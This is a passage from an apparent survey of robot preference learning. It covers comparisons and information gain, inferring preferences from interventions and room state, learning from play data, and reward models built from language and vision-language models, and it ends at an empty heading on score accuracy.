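In the sequence method, the robot scores the person's pushes under each candidate reward function. It adds up the rewards of all the trajectories the pushes produced, counting later ones more, and subtracts a penalty for effort. It then compares this score with the best possible under the same reward function in the same number of pushes. If someone who cared only about speed could have done far better with three pushes, this person probably doesn't care only about speed. Searching for the best series of pushes is slow, so the robot does it in advance for each candidate.

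Nine people each corrected the two arms in five runs, and the robot had to identify the right reward function out of three. The sequence method was right 82% of the time, the final method 53%, and the independent method, which interprets each push separately, 31%. Guessing would be right 33% of the time, so the independent method did no better than chance. Results varied a lot, though, and choosing among three candidates is much easier than estimating weights from scratch.

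The sequence method's advantage depends on the pushes interfering with one another. In a browser-based simulation with 15 participants, the final method did about as well as the sequence method with a single robot, because people could correct the robot's path almost completely, but it did much worse with a team of two. The final method is simpler and may often be good enough for one arm carrying one mug, although it learns nothing until the delivery is over.

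### Asking which is better

To correct an arm, a person has to stand next to it and react in time. A comparison requires neither. For two trajectories, the noisily rational formula simplifies to

P(ξ₁ over ξ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[R(ξ₁) − R(ξ₂)])),

so only the difference in reward matters.

Each answer gives the robot at most one bit of information, which is enough to halve a set of equally likely possibilities (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, 2020). Picking one reward function out of 1,000 can therefore take ten answers, even if every question splits the remaining candidates evenly and the person never makes a mistake. But the robot can choose questions about exactly what it is still uncertain about.

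In the four-path example, one demonstration of B left the robot with a probability of 0.31 that the person cares only about the laptop, 0.31 that they care only about their own space and 0.38 that they care about both. To distinguish the first two, the robot asks the person to choose between paths C and D. Path C keeps the mug away from the laptop but not the person, and D does the reverse. With β = 1, someone who cares only about the laptop would choose C with probability 0.88, someone who cares only about their own space with probability 0.12, and someone who cares about both with probability 0.5.

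The person answers C. The robot's beliefs move to 0.55 for laptop only, 0.07 for space only and 0.38 for both. The probability of both hasn't changed because that hypothesis gives C a probability of 0.5, the same as the robot's overall prediction before the answer. If a lamp now blocks path B, the robot has a reason to choose C over D that it didn't have after the demonstration alone.

The two kinds of evidence are easier to compare if the person never makes mistakes. Demonstrating B then shows only that neither weight is negative. Answering C shows that the laptop's weight is at least as large as the other, but not how much larger. Jeon and colleagues describe each such answer as cutting the space of possible weights in two. They also point out that if both paths reach the goal, the answer doesn't show how much the person cares about reaching it.

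Paul Christiano and colleagues used comparisons to train neural-network reward functions in 2017. Bıyık writes in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* (2025) that learning from comparisons, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback, has since become the standard technique for aligning foundation models with human preferences. He adds that a household robot can't ask its user thousands of questions to learn one task, so it has to choose its questions well.

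### Choosing the next question

Bıyık and colleagues choose the question with the largest expected information gain. For a question Q, this is

gain(Q) = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)],

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits (1 for a coin toss, 0 for a certainty), and E averages over the weights the robot considers possible. The first term is how unsure the robot is of the answer. The second is how unsure a person who knows their own weights would be. A good question is therefore one that the robot can't predict but the person finds easy.

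Here are the values for some questions in the four-path example, after the demonstration of B:

| Question | Robot's uncertainty (bits) | Person's uncertainty (bits) | Expected gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C or D? | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| B or C? | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.08 |
| A or B? | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |
| C or an identical copy of C? | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

"A or B?" is fairly easy to answer, but all three hypotheses favour B by the same amount, so the answer can't show which hypothesis is right. Asking about two copies of C is pointless, but an earlier method called volume removal would rate that question as highly as "C or D?", because it looks only for questions whose answers the robot considers equally likely. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with identical options always ties for best under that method. In practice, volume removal tends to produce options too similar for people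 to tell apart. In their example, a self-driving car asks whether you would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour.

Bıyık and colleagues tested both methods with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 people on a real robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions per task, half from each method. People found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks. On the simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those questions, but the researchers didn't ask about this for the real arm. Bıyık later wrote that his own group's method needed about a tenth as much data as its rivals at the time.

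The robot can use the same calculation to decide when to stop asking questions. Someone first has to decide how large a penalty, in bits, each question should carry for the person's time or annoyance. The robot then stops once no question is expected to provide more information than its penalty.

The formula also doesn't account for repetition. After the answer C, the best next question in the example is "C or D?" again, with an expected gain of 0.20 bits, because the model treats each answer as an independent choice. A real person would probably give the same answer and wonder whether the robot had registered the first one. Bıyık and colleagues suggest that the cost of a question could depend on how many similar ones the person has already seen. They also mention later research which found that easy questions can mislead people into thinking the robot has learned less than it has.

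### Demonstrate first, then ask

Demonstrations give a rough idea of the whole task and comparisons settle details, so it seems natural to start with a demonstration. Bıyık and colleagues prove that, under the noisily rational model, this order gives at least as much information as the reverse. A demonstration is equally informative whether it comes first or last, but the robot can ask better comparison questions after seeing one.

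In the simulations, the order made a small but consistent difference, and having a demonstration made a much larger one. In a driving task, one demonstration followed by ten comparisons brought the robot as close to the true weights as 30 comparisons alone. Without the demonstration, it took 35 comparisons to do as well in a lunar-landing game and 20 with a robot arm.

The robot arm learned more slowly with three demonstrations than with one, which Bıyık and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of demonstrating well on it. Poor demonstrations can make the robot confident in the wrong weights, and it then needs more questions to recover. Learning slowed even though the robot was set to treat demonstrations as weak evidence, with β set to 0.02 for demonstrations and 1 for comparisons.

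Fifteen people then taught a real robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. They used one system that learned from five demonstrations and another that learned from one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Participants thought the second system did the task better and would rather use it again. Many of the robots trained only on demonstrations didn't reach for the goal. They had learned to put too much weight on avoiding the block, which was closer to the arm than before in one of the test scenes.

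However, people didn't find the mixed system any easier to use. The robot took about 45 seconds to generate each question, and several participants complained about the wait.

### Learning from all three without features

The methods so far rely on a list of known features. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) instead train neural networks to score each state directly, and they turn every input into comparisons. The robot makes slightly bent copies of a demonstrated trajectory and trains the networks to score the original above the copies. A corrected stretch of motion should score above bent copies of itself and above what the robot was doing before the correction. In a ranking, the preferred trajectory should score above the other. All these comparisons use the two-option formula, so the robot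 can add their errors together and train on the total.

This works only if the person's input is better than the nearby alternatives. If someone's hand drifts towards the laptop during a demonstration, some of the bent copies may be better than the original, and the robot will learn to avoid them.

Mehta and Losey simulated people teaching a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee close to a table or around a laptop. The robot learned better from two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons than from any six inputs of only one or two kinds. It also did about as well as a robot that used Jeon and colleagues' approach and was given all the relevant features in advance.

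They tested the method with 15 people, five for each of three tasks, against three rival methods that also started without features. Its motions came closest to the ideal on the task of keeping away from the person. On the other two tasks it clearly beat two of the rivals, but not behaviour cloning with optional corrections. Teaching and training took about ten minutes for each of the two best methods and more than 15 for each of the others. With only five people per task, these results are suggestive at best.

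In another simulation, with 20 inputs, the networks did no better than feature-based methods when all the features were known, and they did worse on some tasks. They did better mainly when a relevant feature was missing. A designer who is confident about which features matter should probably use them.

### When the person does nothing

Generalist policies such as π0.7 start with broad skills, but Bıyık writes that specialising one for a new task usually takes hundreds of expert demonstrations. His article is about replacing those demonstrations with feedback that ordinary users can give. Each comparison provides little information, so his group has tried to get more out of it. For example, people can say how much better one option is, or whether they want more or less of something, such as speed.

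The group also learns from the moments when people take over from a robot, and from those when they could have but didn't. Its method, MILE, assumes that the person compares the action they would take with the one they expect from the robot. Put simply,

P(intervene) = F(value of own action − value of robot's expected action − c),

where c is the effort of stepping in, and F is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose c is 1. If both actions are equally good, the person steps in 16% of the time, and if their own is better by 3, they do so 98% of the time. When they watch the mug approach the laptop and do nothing, the robot can infer that its route is probably acceptable.

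That is much more evidence than a robot gets by learning only from interventions, and it takes no extra effort from the person. But the person has to be watching, or the robot will mistake inattention for approval. Even someone who is watching may not intervene because they expect the robot to turn away in time, which is why MILE models what the person believes the robot will do.

### What an intact vase reveals

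People have usually been living in a room for a while before a robot arrives, so the room's state already reflects some of what they want. In the main example in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door but forgets to say that it shouldn't break the vase on the way. Alice has been walking around the room herself, and most careless routes would have broken the vase. It is still intact, so she probably cares about it.

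To make this inference, the robot considers every past that could have led to the present state s₀:

P(s₀ | w) = Σ P(ξ | w),

where the sum runs over all trajectories that end in s₀. It then looks for the weights that make the present state most likely. This is inverse reinforcement learning from the last frame of a demonstration, with the rest of the film missing.

Suppose someone has carried coffee across the table 20 times, and each trip past the laptop had a 10% chance of ruining it. In the four-path example, a person who cares only about the laptop passes it on 12% of trips, and one who cares only about their own space passes it on 50%. The laptop survives all 20 trips with probability 0.79 for the first person and 0.36 for the second. If the robot considered the two equally likely beforehand, finding the laptop intact raises its belief that the person cares about it to 69%. If the laptop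 were still intact after 100 trips, that belief would be 98%. If nobody has ever carried coffee across this table, the robot can't learn anything about the person's preferences from the working laptop.

So the robot needs to know how long people have been acting in the room, what state the room was in when they started, what would have happened if they had been careless, and whether anyone has bought something new, such as a laptop. Shah and colleagues give their robot hand-coded features and a correct model of how the world works, and in the main tests they also tell it the room's earlier state. They acknowledge that these assumptions are unrealistic.

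In small simulated worlds, the robot avoided the vase and also a toy train that would break if stepped on. When it found two apples in a basket, it went on picking apples without being told to. In another test, one of two batteries was missing and the toy train was still running, so the robot gave the train the remaining battery. It couldn't tell whether Alice wanted the train to run or disliked batteries, but either explanation led to the right action here. Methods that penalise every side effect let the train run down unless the stated task included keeping it running.

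The robot failed when the vase stood far from Alice's usual route. She would never have broken that vase whether or not she cared about it, so the robot gave it almost no weight and broke it on the way to the door. Robots using methods that penalise side effects did not break it. The robot can also mistake habit for preference. Alice's route usually crossed a carpet, so the robot inferred that she slightly liked standing on carpets.

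### What each source can't express

A correction takes little effort. In the method of Bajcsy and colleagues, however, the robot interprets a push as a change to the mug's path, not its timing, so someone who wants the arm to slow down near their face can't communicate that by pushing. People also can't correct a mistake the robot hasn't made yet.

Comparisons are also easy to answer, but the answers don't include reasons. If both paths go over the keyboard, the person still has to pick one, unless the designer adds an option to reject both. The robot also can't learn about a feature if the two options it shows never differ in that feature. Later sections discuss how the robot can look for such gaps, and what happens when the answers come from several people or from one person in different moods.

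Traces in the world require no extra effort from people, but they reveal only preferences that leave a visible mark. A robot that sees an intact laptop may infer that people keep coffee away from it, but nothing in the room shows how close to someone's face the robot may swing a hot mug.

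## What can be learned from unstructured play?

Before a robot can carry coffee the way someone likes, it must be able to pick up a mug and move it. One easy way to teach such skills is with play data, which is recorded while a person handles objects as they please.

*Learning Latent Plans from Play* (Lynch, Khansari et al., 2019) describes this kind of play as deliberate. For example, someone steering a robot arm sees a ball next to a cup and, out of curiosity, decides to get the ball into the cup. They choose whether to place, toss or bounce it in, do it, and move on to whatever interests them next. The recording contains what the robot sensed and how it moved, but not what the person was trying to do at any moment.

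People know what drawers are for and tend to open them during play, whereas random movement rarely opens one. Play is also quicker to collect than demonstrations of assigned tasks, because nobody has to mark where one action ends and the next begins, or reset the scene between recordings.

### From a recording to a policy

To train on play, which is recorded without goals, Lynch and colleagues add the goals afterwards by relabelling. They take a short stretch of play and treat the state at its end as the goal. If a ball ended up in a cup, the recorded actions are an example of how to get it there, even if the person was trying to do something else.

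Their method, Play-LMP (short for "latent motor plans"), trains three neural networks together by repeating these steps:

1. Take a random window of 32 steps from the recording. At 30 steps a second, this is just over a second of play.
2. Treat the first state in the window as the start, s, and the last as the goal, g.
3. Give the whole window to the first network, the plan recogniser. It outputs a probability distribution over plans, where a plan, z, is a list of numbers that summarises how the person got from s to g. Nobody decides in advance what the numbers mean.
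4. Give only s and g to the second network, the plan proposer, which outputs its own distribution over plans.
5. Draw a plan from the recogniser's distribution and give it to the third network, the policy, along with the goal and the current state. The policy tries to reproduce the person's action at each step.
6. Adjust all three networks to reduce the loss.

The loss has two parts:

L = −(1/32) Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ, g, z) + η · KL( q(z | window) ‖ p(z | s, g) ).

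The first part is small when the policy π gives the recorded actions a high probability. The second is a KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is small when the proposer's distribution p, based only on the start and the goal, is close to the recogniser's distribution q, based on the whole window. η sets the weight of the second part. Lynch and colleagues write it as β, but it is unrelated to the rationality coefficient. If η is too large, the policy tends to ignore the plan, and they found that a value below 1 was enough to prevent this.

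When the robot is in use, the user supplies a goal, such as a picture of the finished scene. There is no recorded window to recognise, so the proposer produces a plan for reaching the goal. The policy follows that plan for 32 steps, and then the proposer produces a new one.

The method needs plans because there are usually many ways to get from one state to another. Suppose someone playing with a mug moves it from one side of a laptop to the other, passing in front of the laptop half the time and behind it the other half. A policy that learned the average of these movements would carry the mug straight over the keyboard. If the two routes have different plans, the policy can follow one of them.

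An hour of play contains 108,000 steps, and a 32-step window can start at almost any of them, so the hour yields about 108,000 training examples without any labelling. But neighbouring windows share all but one of their steps, and an hour contains only 3,375 windows that don't overlap.

### How play compares with demonstrations

Lynch and colleagues tested the method in simulation, with a robot arm at a desk that had a sliding door, a drawer, a block and three buttons. They chose 18 tasks, such as opening the drawer or putting the block on a shelf, and collected 100 demonstrations of each, about 90 minutes in total. They used behaviour cloning to train a separate policy for each task.

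When the robot was given the exact positions of the objects, these 18 specialist policies succeeded 70.3% of the time on average. A single Play-LMP policy, trained on up to three hours of play with no information about the tasks, succeeded 85.5% of the time. With only 30 minutes of play, a third as much data as the specialists used, it still succeeded 71.8% of the time.

Play probably helps because it covers more situations. To measure coverage, Lynch and colleagues took 11 measurements of the objects, such as the block's position and how far the drawer was open, divided each into ten ranges, and counted how many different combinations came up. For the same collection time, play reached 4.2 times as many combinations as the demonstrations and 14.4 times as many as random exploration.

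This breadth reduces the drift that affects cloned policies. When Lynch and colleagues moved the gripper up to 40 centimetres from its usual starting position, policies trained on demonstrations got worse quickly, while those trained on play were less affected. The play-trained policies also tried again after failing, and in one run the robot closed the sliding door on its third attempt. People at play often drop a block and pick it up again, which shows a robot how to recover, but sets of expert demonstrations normally leave such recordings out.

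All the play and tests took place at the same desk, so the results don't show that a robot could learn from play in a living room and then work in a kitchen. Lynch and colleagues also assume that the person plays with everything fairly evenly. If the person spent the whole hour pressing buttons, the robot would learn little about drawers.

### When the end of a window isn't the goal

A one-second window is often too short for someone to achieve anything. If it begins as a person reaches for a mug, it may end before they touch the mug. Relabelling then sets the goal to leaving the mug exactly where it was, which doesn't explain why the person reached for it.

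*PLATO* (Belkhale and Sadigh, 2022) uses contact to find better goals. It divides play into the approach to an object, the contact and what happens afterwards. It takes the goal from the end of the contact or from the period after it, so if someone slides a block and lets go, the goal can be wherever the block comes to rest. The policy learns the approach and the contact together, with the same goal for both, so it learns to reach for the block as part of moving it.

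PLATO also changes the hidden variable from a summary of what the robot did, as in Play-LMP, to a summary of what happened to the object during contact. Belkhale and Sadigh call this an affordance, meaning a property of an object that determines how someone can use it. For example, a handle can be turned and a drawer can be pulled. At test time, the network that proposes an affordance receives only the object's current and goal states. When they also gave it the robot's starting position, performance fell on most tasks, perhaps because the network came to rely on details of the robot's position that differed at test time.

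In a simulated room with a drawer, a cabinet and a block, PLATO closed the cabinet every time, while Play-LMP and a simpler version without plans never did. The older methods also did well on easier pushing tasks. The main weakness of the evidence is that scripts generated most of the play. Belkhale and Sadigh used human play only in a two-dimensional block world. PLATO still beat the other methods there, but all of them did worse than on scripted play. They attributed this to clumsy movements, since steering a robot is difficult.

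Contact improves the guess about what the person was trying to do, but the guess can still be wrong. If the gripper knocks over a mug by accident, PLATO will record the fallen mug as the goal.

### Playing by hand

Steering a robot is also slow. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2023) point out in *MimicPlay* that a person can do by hand in five seconds what takes 90 seconds through a robot. They therefore record people playing with their own hands. Ten minutes of this contains about as much activity as three hours of play with a steered robot.

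A human hand doesn't move like a gripper, so MimicPlay uses video of human hands and robot demonstrations for different purposes. Two cameras track the hand in three dimensions, and a planner learns to predict the hand's next movements from the current scene and an image of the goal. Like Play-LMP, the planner allows for several possible paths. A second network learns to turn the planner's output into robot movements, using 20 or 40 demonstrations per task in which people steer the robot.

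Wang and colleagues tested this on a real arm. These are the average success rates on three kitchen tasks, each with at least three stages:

| Method | 20 demonstrations per task | 40 demonstrations per task |
|---|---|---|
| Play-LMP | 7% | 13% |
| MimicPlay without hand play | 23% | 40% |
| MimicPlay | 47% | 70% |

The comparison is slightly unfair to Play-LMP. It received ten extra minutes of robot data in place of the hand play, to keep the total collection time equal, but it was originally trained on hours of play. Comparing MimicPlay with and without hand play is a better test of what the hand play adds. With 40 demonstrations, adding hand play raised success from 40% to 70%.

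Hand play also helped the robot with new combinations of familiar steps. On three desk tasks that weren't in its training demonstrations, hand play raised the success rate from 10% to 47%. Half as much hand play raised it to 27%. The robot still succeeded at the hardest task only 20% of the time. Each planner works only in the scene where the hand play took place.

### Who supplies the goal?

None of these methods infers what the user wants. For a person at play, the probability of a behaviour b in state s is

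P(b | s) = Σ P(g | s) · P(b | s, g),

where the sum runs over every goal g the person might have. Play-LMP learns an approximation to P(b | s, g), which describes how people reach a given goal. P(g | s) describes which goals they choose while playing. The robot doesn't need to learn this, because at test time the user provides the goal.

This is also why relabelling can treat accidents as successes. Lynch and colleagues describe a sample of play in which a person pushes the door open with a block, drops the block inside the cabinet and then drops it off the table. Each outcome becomes a goal, and the actions before it show how to achieve it. A robot trained in this way on play with a mug could learn to put it down next to someone or drop it on the floor, depending on which picture it was given as a goal.

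How often people do something during play is a poor guide to what they want from a robot. Suppose that in an hour someone presses a red button 60 times and puts a mug on a coaster three times. If the robot treated these as noisily rational choices between two options with β = 1, it would infer that pressing the button has a reward 3 points higher. But the person may just have enjoyed watching a light go on. They might want a robot to put their mug on the coaster every morning and never want it to press the button.

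A picture of the goal also doesn't specify how to get there. Suppose the user provides a picture of the mug beside them, and the recorded play includes ten moves of an empty mug between the same two places, four of them over the laptop. A policy that reproduced the play faithfully would carry a full mug over the laptop in about 40% of deliveries, and the result would match the picture whenever nothing spilled.

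Lynch and colleagues acknowledge this limitation with the example of a user who wants the robot to open a drawer slowly. They suggest giving the plan recogniser a complete example of the motion, but then the user would be providing a demonstration. MimicPlay already does something similar. Its user provides a video of the whole task, done by hand or with the robot, and each frame in turn becomes the next goal. A video can show a route around the laptop, but the robot cannot tell whether the person took it to protect the laptop or because it was convenient.

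Users can also state the goal in words. Kotb, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *DreamFormer*, describe an earlier method in which people wrote instructions for only about 1% of the play recordings, and one policy learned to follow either an instruction or a goal image. Their own system uses play to train a world model, a network that predicts what happens after each action. It then learns a policy inside the world model by imitating expert demonstrations paired with instructions. In a simulated room that wasn't in the training data, it completed an average of 1.30 tasks in a chain of five, compared with 0.67 for a cloned policy. This suggests that a robot can use what it learns from play about how objects behave in a new place, at least modestly, but it still learns the tasks from demonstrations and instructions.

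### What people choose to try

People can reveal more about what they want when they explore what a robot could do for them. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) studied this with Kuri, a small wheeled robot that helps people find lost items. They asked 25 people to design four signals for it, such as one to show that it was searching. Each signal combined a video on the robot's screen, a sound and a head movement, which people chose from 5,192 videos, 867 sounds and 2,125 movements.

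Participants browsed up to 100 previews at a time and tried the ones that interested them on the real robot. They each tried about 73 behaviours, spending an average of nine seconds on each. They could also pick a favourite from three options, which took about 27 seconds each time. An article from the University of Southern California, where the researchers work, says people found the browsing fun and compared it to the video game *The Sims*.

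Dennler and colleagues' method, CLEA, uses what people tried and what they ignored to learn features. It takes two behaviours, A and P, from one group and a third, N, from the other, and trains a network to reduce

max( d(A, P) − d(A, N) + m, 0 ),

where d is the squared distance between two behaviours' features and m is a margin. The loss is zero once A is closer to P than to N by at least m. Repeating this for many such triplets gives similar features to behaviours that people tended to treat alike.

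To test the features, Dennler and colleagues asked 42 other people to rank behaviours from least to most favourite, and measured how well a weighted sum of the features could predict each person's preferences. They ran 15 tests, covering the three kinds of behaviour and five lengths of feature list, and features trained with CLEA did best in 13. According to the USC article, CLEA needed 80% less data than methods that learn features from the behaviours alone. However, when the researchers predicted the rankings of head movements with a neural network instead of a weighted sum, features from a network with random weights did about as well as CLEA's.

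CLEA can learn this from exploration because its data include the options people passed over as well as the ones they chose. A recording of play shows only what the person did, so the robot has to infer what else they considered.

CLEA learns which differences matter to people, but not which side of a difference they prefer. Swapping the labels "tried" and "ignored" throughout the data would not change its loss. If a person browsing ways of carrying coffee tries the slow ones and skips the fast ones, CLEA could learn that speed matters, but it would still need rankings or some other evidence to learn that this person prefers slow. It is reasonable not to treat trying a behaviour as preferring it, because participants also tried some behaviours just to see what the robot could do.

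The study therefore supports a limited exception to the argument above. The participants' exploration revealed something about their preferences, but they had a design task and were customising a robot for their own use, so they weren't playing in Lynch and colleagues' sense. Dennler and colleagues also note that people who already know a robot well may have no reason to explore.

### When robots do the playing

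People can only play for a limited time, so researchers have also trained robots to generate play. Dinyari, Sermanet and Lynch (2020), in *Learning to Play by Imitating Humans*, trained a policy to clone 32 minutes of human play, then let it play by itself in simulation. Training on the human play alone gave a success rate of 65.6% on the same 18 tasks as before, and adding ten hours of cloned play raised it to 74.6%. Adding random movements lowered the success rate, as did adding cloned play from a smaller network, which reduced it to 54.2%. The imitation therefore has to be good enough to preserve the variety of human play.

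*PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) needs no human play. A vision-language model proposes a task, such as pushing an object forward, based on what is on the table, and a pretrained robot policy attempts it. The model varies the wording because unusual instructions make the policy behave in more varied ways. The robot can run for up to eight hours without supervision. Yin and colleagues collected 30 hours of robot play with a few toys, some blocks and a towel, and used it to train a world model that predicts video.

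World models trained on successful demonstrations often predict success when the real robot would fail. Yin and colleagues trained models on six hours each of demonstrations, human play and robot play, and the one trained on robot play predicted missed grasps, slips and collisions most accurately. Their full system's predictions of how often 18 policies would succeed had a correlation of 0.88 with results on a real robot. The model trained on human play made the worst predictions of success rates. Yin and colleagues suggest that varied data can hurt if it doesn't resemble what robot policies do.

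They also used reinforcement learning to improve policies inside the world model, which raised success on the real robot by up to 65%. The thirty hours of play did not provide the reward this required, so they trained a model of task progress on a small number of demonstrations to supply it.

*PlayPolicy* (He, Dou and colleagues, 2026) again starts with human play. It trains a policy to imitate about 15 minutes of someone playing with a cube through a robot hand, then lets the policy play by itself to collect data for a world model. To turn the cube to a requested orientation, the robot samples 1,024 short action sequences from the play policy, predicts the outcome of each and begins the one that comes closest to the goal. It then repeats the process from the new position.

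In simulation, planning with the play policy brought the cube to within about 34 degrees of the goal in 91.4% of trials, compared with 53.9% for a policy trained on the same data by relabelling and 36.7% for the play policy without a goal or planning. Ordinary reinforcement learning needed about 490 times as much interaction to reach a similar success rate, although it became more precise with unlimited practice. On a real hand, He and colleagues report success rates of 90.0% with planning and 38.3% without, but they call these results provisional in their conclusion. In their abstract, they also claim a 69.6% improvement over relabelling in the real world, but that figure matches the simulated results, and they didn't test the relabelled policy on the real hand.

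PlayPolicy uses the goal only during planning, so a designer could replace it with a richer objective without collecting new play. A coffee robot could sample many ways of moving the mug, predict how each would unfold, and score them with a reward function learned from the user's corrections or comparisons. It would need this reward function because PlayPolicy's own score rates each sequence only by the predicted moment that comes closest to the goal, and so wouldn't penalize a detour over the keyboard.

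Robot play lacks the evidence about people that human play provides. Human play reveals little about what someone wants from a robot, but it does show some of their habits, such as which objects they bother with, how they hold them and what they avoid. He and colleagues rely on these habits for safety. They argue that safe play is hard to define but easy to show, so their robot learns it from the person's example. The robot then collects hours of data by itself, which add information about how the cube moves but none about the person.

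In PlayWorld, the robot doesn't even have a person's play as an example. Yin and colleagues had to limit the robot's joint movements and instruct the vision-language model to watch for objects drifting out of reach. A person playing at the table would have kept objects within reach without being told. The vision-language model also selects what the robot tries, so the goals in the recordings reflect the model's training and the researchers' prompts.

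## Can foundation models supply the objective?

Most people would agree that coffee should stay in the mug and away from laptops. Text and images from the internet contain a lot of this common knowledge, so a model pretrained on them may be able to supply parts of an objective that nobody has stated or demonstrated. Researchers have tried using language models to judge whether an outcome fits a description of what the person wants, and to write reward functions as code. They have also tried using vision-language models to score videos of the robot at work.

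### Judging an outcome from a description

In 2023, Minae Kwon and colleagues used a language model as a judge in *Reward Design with Language Models*. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The user says in words what they want, or gives a few examples.
2. The learning agent completes an episode, and a script turns the outcome into text.
3. A language model receives both texts and answers whether the outcome fits what the user wants.
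4. The script converts "yes" into a reward of 1 and "no" into 0, and reinforcement learning uses that reward.

Kwon and colleagues tested this on games and negotiations, whose outcomes are easy to put into words, but a robot's motion is harder to describe. Suppose a user asks for coffee and adds "be careful with my things", and the model judges whether the robot followed the request by reading a script's description of what happened. The model will probably answer no if the description includes the mug passing five centimetres above an open laptop, but it will answer yes if the description says only that the mug arrived. The model can therefore catch only the kinds of mistakes that the script's author designed it to describe.

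### Writing the reward as code

Eureka, which Jason Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a language model to write the reward function. The model receives a description of the task and the simulator's code, which lists the variables it can use, and writes several candidate reward functions. Eureka trains a policy on each one with reinforcement learning, measures how well each policy does the task, and gives the results to the language model, which writes an improved set of candidates.

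For the coffee task, such a program might subtract points for the mug's distance from the person and for its tilt. A designer can read and edit the program much more easily than a neural network. But it shares a weakness with hand-coded features. Zhang and colleagues point out in their survey of progress rewards that it can reward the wrong behaviour if the available variables leave out something important (here, perhaps, the laptop's position). Eureka also needs a fixed measure of success, so someone must already have defined the goal.

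ELEMENTAL, by Letian Chen and colleagues (2025), also uses demonstrations. A vision-language model writes the feature functions, and inverse reinforcement learning infers their weights in the reward from the demonstrations. In the four-path example, the model might propose the distances from the laptop and from the person as features. Inverse reinforcement learning would then estimate their weights, though, as usual, different weights might fit the same demonstrations. A later section covers other ways to choose features with language.

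People also change their minds. Srivastava, Wang and colleagues built *ROSETTA*, which rewrites the reward each time a person comments on a video of the robot. If the person says "Actually red", a model uses their earlier requests and images of the last run to expand this into "Put the red cube on the bottom instead of the purple cube." It then plans the task in stages, and a second model turns the plan into several versions of the reward code. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on each version, and the person picks the video they like best.

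Srivastava and colleagues tested ROSETTA in simulation on 116 requests, in sequences of two to four. People were more satisfied with the robot's behaviour after 86% of their requests, and the policies succeeded 87% of the time on average. Given one round of feedback, Eureka and a similar system did about as well as ROSETTA when the person corrected the robot's work on the same task, but much worse when the person changed the task. Both were designed to improve performance on a fixed goal over several rounds, so this test didn't suit them.

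A high success rate may be weak evidence that a policy does what the person wants, because the model also writes the test for success. One person wanted the robot to push a ball to a place beside a bin instead of picking it up. The policies with high success rates picked it up anyway. The person preferred one that pushed the ball gently but never reached the target, so its success rate was zero. Overall, people chose the policy with the highest success rate only 66% of the time.

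Errors can also carry over from one request to the next, because the model starts from the previous reward code. In one case, the code wrongly set the robot's target ten centimetres above an apple. The robot happened to learn the task anyway, but the next version of the reward kept the mistake, and with that version the robot never lowered its gripper far enough to pick up the apple.

### Scoring a video

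Reward code requires the positions of objects, which are easy to get in a simulator but hard to get in a kitchen. A vision-language model can score the robot's progress on a task using only camera images and an instruction.

Zhang and colleagues group these methods by where the score comes from. The simplest use a pretrained model unchanged. TOPReward, for example, asks the model whether the robot has completed the task and uses the probability of the answer "true" as the reward. This requires no training, but the survey describes such scores as rough priors that usually need rescaling or careful prompting. A second group learns from the order of events in demonstrations or from comparisons. A third fine-tunes a vision-language model to answer questions about progress directly.

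Methods that learn from the order of events usually label frame t of a successful T-frame video as t/T complete. A model trained only on such videos can learn to raise its score as time passes, whatever the robot does. This is a serious problem in reinforcement learning, where the robot mostly fails at first and the model has to recognise those failures.

### Where the examples of failure come from

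Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, create failures by playing part of a successful video backwards. If a clip runs forward to frame i and then back by k frames, its labels are

1/T, 2/T, …, i/T, (i−1)/T, …, (i−k)/T.

If a ten-frame video plays to frame 6 and then rewinds three frames, the labels rise to 0.6 and then fall to 0.3. If the robot has just grasped a cup at frame 6, the clip looks as though the robot then drops it. The model also learns to give a score of zero when the video doesn't match the instruction.

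In a simulated test, ReWiND ranked failed, nearly successful and successful attempts. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.82 with the correct one, compared with 0.56 for a version trained without rewinding.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) pair the same video with different instructions. Suppose a video shows a robot putting a pepper in a pot. If the instruction is "place pepper in the shelf", the video shows partial progress, because the robot moved the pepper. If it is "clean the pot on the stove", the video shows no progress. Language models write these alternative instructions, and a vision-language model rejects those that don't fit the video. Lee and colleagues also cut successful videos short, before the robot has finished, and add real trials that people had already scored.

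The resulting scores run from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Lee and colleagues chose this scale after experiments in simulation, where robots learned much faster from predicted progress scores than from predictions of success or failure. They used about 45,000 scored examples to fine-tune the four- and eight-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model. Without the invented failures, the smaller model's average error rose from 0.85 points to 1.45.

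It is often hard to say how much progress a failed attempt made, but easy to say that a successful one was better. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, use this to learn from failures that nobody has scored. They collected over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people, and trained a model to predict progress and success at each frame. It also learns to choose the better of two videos, using three kinds of pair:

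- a success and a failure at the same task, or two attempts that got different distances
- a video that matches the instruction and one of a different task
- a video playing forwards and one that is partly or wholly reversed

*Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) relies on time order alone. It takes 11 evenly spaced frames from each recording and trains three separate models. The first predicts which of two frames is closer to the goal, the second estimates progress in steps of 0.1, and the third predicts whether the task is complete.

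### How accurate are the scores?

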